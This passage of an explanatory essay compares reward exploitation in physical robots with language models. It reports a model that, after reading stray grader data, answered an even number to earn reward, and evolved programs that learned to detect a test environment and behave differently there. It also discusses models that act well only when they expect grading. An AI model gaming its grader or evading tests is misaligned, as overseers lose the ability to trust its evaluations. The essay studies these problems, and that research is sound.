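### What the robots could not teach

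The robots had no information about how their rewards worked. Leo's learning program received a number for each step, and its data did not describe the toe sensor, the reward formula or the researchers. The program could learn to exploit a broken sensor, but it could not anticipate being checked and adjust its behavior for a test.

A language model can base its behaviour on what it expects to be rewarded. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but an apparently stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

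The test resembles a "trip wire", which Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Engineers would deliberately leave a weakness in the reward and watch whether the machine used it. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a sufficiently capable machine might recognise the trap and avoid it. This is a serious problem for any test that depends on the model believing the situation is real, and it is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training.

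Programs that don't reason can also behave differently during a test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria evolved small computer programs that copied themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation he measured the program's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying there, so they weren't deleted.

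Ofria then randomised the test inputs so the programs couldn't recognise them. The programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

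This experiment is a better warning about unreliable tests than any of the physical robots. But Ofria only had to change the test to change what evolved, while a language model may already have learned from its training data how companies test their models, and can apply that knowledge to a test it has never seen. Højmark and colleagues point out that a well-intentioned model and a reward-seeking one can look identical while being graded. Further training against bad behaviour might then change only what the model believes about its grader.

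Ng's three tests for diagnosing a faulty helicopter controller start with a controller that flies badly. They don't address a model that behaves well whenever it predicts that it will be graded, because engineers then have no failure to examine.

### Russell, Ng and the relevance of the robots

Ng and Russell, who had worked together on reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning, later took different views of the risks from advanced AI. In 2015 Ng dismissed fears of hostile AI. Russell sees the risks as a continuation of a familiar problem, in which a machine pursues the goal it has instead of the one its designers intended.

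The record from physical robots supports Ng on hostility, since nothing in these cases suggests that a machine will turn against people because it has become more capable. The controllers failed because of inaccurate models, badly chosen rewards, missing data or broken parts. In many cases, engineers found and fixed the cause within a project, sometimes by changing one term in a formula.

Russell's argument doesn't require a hostile machine. A robot that taps the underside of a cup has no ill will, and a much more capable system could do serious harm without any. The real disagreement is over whether engineers can keep finding and fixing such errors as they have so far.

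One objection, which fits Ng's side well, is that each bad reward might simply be one designer's mistake, to be fixed by designing a better reward. Amodei and colleagues reply that many of these mistakes have common causes, such as rewards that depend on imperfect sensors, so researchers should look for general solutions. The robots give this reply some support, since Leo's toe sensor, the Roomba's bumpers and the camera in front of the simulated hand all measured something close to what the designers wanted, but not exactly that.

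Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about how evolution will respond to a given score, but still get comical results when they start a new simulation. These are acceptable in a simulation, and usually on a small robot. Amodei and colleagues accept that engineers can correct most of today's errors as they arise, but expect this to become harder as machines act for longer and in more complicated surroundings.

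In the o3 experiment, Højmark and colleagues found a tendency that grew during ordinary training and that a good test score wouldn't have revealed, which is the kind of problem that worries Russell. But they treated it much as Ng treated a wobbling helicopter, as a fault with a particular cause that engineers can isolate with a well-chosen comparison. They can measure the fault, but they warn that it may be hard to train away.
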